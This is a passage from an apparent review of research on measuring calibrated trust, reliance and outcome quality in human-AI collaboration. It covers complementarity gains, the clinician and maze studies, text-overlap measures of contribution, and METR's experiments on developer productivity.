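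Participants' answers show why a single trust score would have been misleading. One participant followed the chatbot's carbonara recipe with great success, but another would use the chatbot only for inspiration because he couldn't verify its facts. People who treated it as a social chatbot forgave more mistakes than those who treated it as a search engine, who were often disappointed. For some, Snapchat's reputation as a commercial platform added to their worries about profit motives and the use of their data. The study has no numerical ratings, so it can't show how large these changes were, but it identifies distinctions that a questionnaire for such chatbots should include.

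### People who leave and models that change

Most of these studies are small, and they tend to lose or exclude the people who trust AI least. In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), participants kept diaries for two weeks about using AI for emotional support. All of them already used it this way at least weekly, so the study left out anyone who distrusted AI too much to confide in it. Of the 32 who began, 24 finished.

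Suppose the eight who left trusted the AI at 3 out of 7 and the 24 who stayed trusted it at 5.5. The average would rise from 4.9 to 5.5 when the eight dropped out, although nobody had changed their mind. Analysing only those who finish, as Shah and colleagues did, prevents this false rise but leaves out the people who may have had the worst experiences. Researchers can at least compare the first ratings of those who stay and those who leave, and ask those who leave why they stopped.

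The AI may also change during a study. Suppose the analyst's trust rises from 70% to 80% over a month, while an update raises the AI's accuracy from 70% to 85%. A researcher who didn't know about the update would conclude that she had started to overtrust the AI by 10 points, when she actually undertrusts it by 5. Recording the model version would show that an update happened, but not how much it changed the accuracy. Researchers could test the AI on the same questions every week and compare each trust rating with that week's score, provided the questions resemble what participants use it for.

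Surveys can also change people's trust. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of respondents said that experiences of invented information had not affected their trust, 20% said they had lost a little and 31% said they had lost a lot. But the survey included an example of such an error, and some participants seem to have lost trust when they read it. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. To measure how much people trust an AI in ordinary use, researchers should ask about trust before showing them its mistakes.

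Privacy limits what researchers can observe. Nearly all the My AI users were unsure what Snapchat did with their data, and many held back personal information as a result. BITE keeps a user's browsing history on her own computer and asks permission to share only the part from between a conversation and the related email. Even so, three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web pages. People may be least willing to share conversations about their health, money or relationships, where misplaced trust could do them the most harm.

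## Measuring the quality of the collaboration

The quality of a collaboration depends on what the user and the AI produce together and how much time and effort it takes the user, so researchers have to measure both as well as trust. A user whose trust in an AI is perfectly calibrated can still hand in a poor report, or spend so long checking it that she would have been quicker alone.

### Outcome measures

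Joint accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. Complementarity means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone:

complementarity gain = joint accuracy − the higher of the person's and the AI's accuracy

The person who made 100 decisions with an AI's advice would have scored 62% alone. The AI scored 80% and the pair 77%, so the complementarity gain is −3 points. The pair's score is 15 points higher than hers would have been alone, a gain researchers call augmentation. Augmentation is the relevant figure for an employer deciding whether to give her the AI. The complementarity gain is relevant when the employer is choosing between the pair and the AI alone.

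*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a pair can also reach an answer that neither partner first proposed. Joint accuracy captures the benefit of this, but counts of accepted and rejected advice do not.

Accuracy doesn't measure the time and effort a task takes, or what the person can still do without the AI. Researchers can time similar tasks with and without the AI and ask people how hard each one felt. To measure unaided skill, they have to test people again without the AI after months of use, alongside a comparison group that never had it. Suppose the analyst's unaided reports improve from 60 to 62 marks over six months, while those of similar analysts without an AI improve from 60 to 70. She may have improved by 8 marks less than she would have without the AI.

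### Do pairs beat the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

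Human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was 73% accurate on both hotel reviews and bird photographs. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, below the AI. On the photographs, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%.

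Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The pattern could also be partly because people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Someone who ignored the AI completely would do as well as the better of the two partners if she was the better one, but worse if the AI was.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35).

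Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI working alone, so the finding about complementarity is based on much less data than the one about augmentation. The complementarity effect stays negative without the outlying experiments, but shrinks to −0.20. The analysis does not cover how people's skills change over time.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the result suggests a reason for the disappointing averages. In most of the older decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, so the person contributed mainly by judging when to overrule the AI.

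### Why a stronger AI is harder to improve on

If people keep every answer the AI agrees with, the pair's gain over the AI is easy to calculate:

gain over the AI = right overrides − wrong overrides

A right override means keeping a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong, and a wrong override means keeping a wrong answer when the AI's advice is right. The person with 100 decisions made 3 right overrides and 6 wrong ones, and the difference is her −3.

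Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She keeps her answer in 75% of the cases where only she is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 75% of the cases where only the AI is right. The table shows the results over 100 two-option decisions as the AI improves and she stays the same.

| AI's accuracy | Cases where only she is right | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Joint accuracy | Complementarity gain |
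|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 15.75 | 5.25 | 80.5% | +10.5 |
| 80% | 14 | 10.5 | 6 | 84.5% | +4.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 88.5% | −1.5 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 1.05 | 7.35 | 91.7% | −6.3 |

Her joint accuracy with the AI rises as the AI improves, while her ability to tell good advice from bad stays the same. But with a better AI, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers she could overrule by mistake. Once the AI is at least 90% accurate, she would score higher by delegating everything to it. To beat the 98% accurate AI, she would have to reject fewer than 4% of its valid corrections while still catching three-quarters of its errors.

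Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their Bayesian model. If AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person with AI assistance. This happens sooner when the person and the AI rely on much of the same information.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could improve on a real AI's answers. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of several people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The best rule the researchers found, which used the AI's and people's confidence, reached 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the AI gave alone. A difference that small could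 easily be chance. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors.

Experts do not always achieve complementarity either. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven judge-advisor studies of clinicians. In three, the clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the paper describes a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

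The published counts suggest instead that clinicians readily overrode the AI, but too often when it was right. In those four studies, clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they rejected the correction 59% to 84% of the time. With knee scans, for example, they overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and scored 77% compared with the AI's 80%.

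### Does calibrated trust improve results?

In the most direct test, 54 participants carried out a simulated search-and-rescue mission with an AI teammate. The teammate used one of four communication modes, based on Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability, benevolence and integrity. The analysis defined calibration as the match between how much people relied on the AI and how well it performed. In one phase of the mission, calibration accounted for 94.7% of the variation in performance.

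A figure that high is suspicious because the analysis used success rates as one sign of miscalibration, so the calibration and performance measures may partly measure the same thing. The experiment also did not show what happens when someone's calibration improves, because the communication modes made little difference to calibration. Participants who were good at the task may simply have scored well on both measures. Average trust rose slightly during the mission, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.116).

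Other evidence suggests a looser connection. When Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its confidence, people's calibration improved but their answers did not. In one of the clinical studies, on ulcerative colitis, clinicians did not rely on the AI appropriately, rejecting 345 of the 519 corrections it got right. The pair still scored 84%, compared with 83% for the clinicians alone and 80% for the AI. Because the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, they could reject much of its help and still score higher with it than without it.

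### Shared understanding and repair

Outcome measures show that a collaboration went badly, but not where it went wrong. If an analyst asks for a section on "growth in the sector" and means revenue, but the AI writes about customer numbers, the section can be useless even if every figure is accurate.

In conversation research, grounding is the process of reaching a shared understanding. One partner says something, the other shows how they understood it, and they ask questions or make corrections until both can carry on. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures this in a puzzle task where one partner describes pieces and the other places them. A language model labels messages as clarification ("which red piece?"), repair ("the one with three stripes") or acceptance ("Done. What is next?"). The researchers then track how the mix of labels changes over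 several puzzles and how many finished puzzles match the target.

They need both measures because a conversation with few clarifications can mean that the partners understand each other well or that neither has noticed a misunderstanding. Human partners typically need fewer words and fewer repairs as they settle on names for things, but AI models may ask few questions from the start. In recordings of the same puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that three models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions and usually went ahead even when they were most uncertain. In a separate test, the models' error rate rose from 0% with very detailed instructions to 77% with vague ones.

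Practitioners interviewed for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) compensate by narrowing the task, asking the system to restate its assumptions, and planning ways to revise or undo its work. A researcher could count how many misunderstandings these steps reveal, and how many turns pass before someone repairs each one. Six turns passed before someone repaired the analyst's invented growth figure.

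A collaboration can still succeed without shared understanding. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), some participants never established common ground with a robot but completed the task by other means. Participants also tolerated misunderstandings if the consequences were minor and they could resolve them in the next exchange.

### Who contributed what

For a written document, researchers often estimate the AI's contribution by comparing its messages with the final text. Text overlap counts shared sequences of words:

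text overlap = three-word sequences in the final text that also appear in the AI's messages / all three-word sequences in the final text

Suppose the AI writes, "The market grew by 14% last year because of strong demand from hospitals." The analyst looks up the figure and changes 14% to 4%. The sentence has 11 three-word sequences, and her edit changes 3 of them, so the overlap is 8 / 11 = 73%. If she instead writes, "Hospitals bought much more last year, so sales across the sector rose 14%," the overlap is zero, although every idea in the sentence came from the AI.

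Semantic similarity can detect the paraphrase. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and researchers compare the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The lists usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96. This measure may treat the sentences with 14% and 4% as nearly identical, even though correcting the figure was the most valuable thing the analyst did. Two people writing independently about the same market will also produce similar texts, so researchers need a baseline from people who wrote without the AI.

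Neither measure shows who had an idea first. If the analyst types a rough argument and the AI polishes it, the final text will resemble the AI's message, which is why Park and colleagues excluded material that participants had already written. Both measures also leave out work that produces no text. For example, an analyst who rejects four bad outlines and uses the fifth unchanged has an overlap of 100%.

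Even a perfect measure of contribution would not show whether the work was divided sensibly. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each had a figure in a maze, and either figure could reach the target. The model decided whose figure would move on each turn. Three models that could solve such mazes alone almost always moved their own figure first when the person had no shorter route, and gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person did. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person in 60% to 65% of moves wherever the figures stood. If one counted only how often the person took part, this model would look the most collaborative of the four. Four of the paper's authors played the human role, so the results are better evidence about the models than about users.

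The maze also shows the difference between taking part and being in control. When a model gave the person the first move, it always recommended a direction, so the person could refuse but the model had framed the choice. Likewise, an analyst who clicks "accept" twenty times has made twenty decisions but may not have steered the work. Researchers usually ask people how much control they felt. In the essay experiment, those who lost confidence in their own writing also felt less control. Researchers can compare such ratings with who proposed each change of direction and how often the user turned one down.

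### Perceived and measured benefit

Users' own estimates are the easiest way to measure what an AI adds, but users can be wrong even about whether it helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited 16 programmers to work on software projects they knew well. They randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 real tasks.

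| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, yet the programmers believed it had taken 80. They were fairly good at judging time in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A similar lack of feedback stops people from learning how reliable an AI is. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster.

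The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to experts on large, familiar projects, and the estimate is uncertain (from 2% to 39%). When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR believes the true benefit was larger, because 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand.

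Programmers may have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Self-reported gains remain much higher than those measured in experiments. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they matter little, such as building an interactive chart that nobody needed. The survey covered different people using later tools than the experiments did, so the gap between the results does not show how far respondents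 overestimated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an AI gets 98% of figures right, and the analyst has stopped checking them. Her report is 98% accurate, better than the 91.7% that the user in the earlier table achieved using her own judgement. But the analyst accepts every wrong figure, so her overreliance is 100%. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying with the system. Accepting every figure might still be the best choice under the rational benchmark if the effort of checking outweighs the benefit of catching errors.

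Her results are good only for as long as the AI's are. If an update lowers its accuracy to 80%, her accuracy also falls to 80%, and nothing she does will reveal the drop. If she instead looked up ten random figures a month, she would have a 62% chance of finding at least two errors in the first month after the update, compared with 2% in a month before it. A researcher who measured only current accuracy would see almost no difference between these two ways of working, but could reveal one by planting errors or making the AI worse, as in the chess experiment.

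Now suppose the analyst knows that 95% of the AI's sentences need no correction, but she checks all 40 anyway. Her calibration is perfect and the finished report is excellent. The checks take 80 minutes, at two minutes each. Assuming the same time lost per error as before, they save her 18 minutes. If the AI's draft saved her 50 minutes of writing, she finishes 12 minutes later than she would have without it. Neither her trust ratings nor the report's accuracy would reveal the problem, and the programmers' estimates suggest she might not notice it herself.
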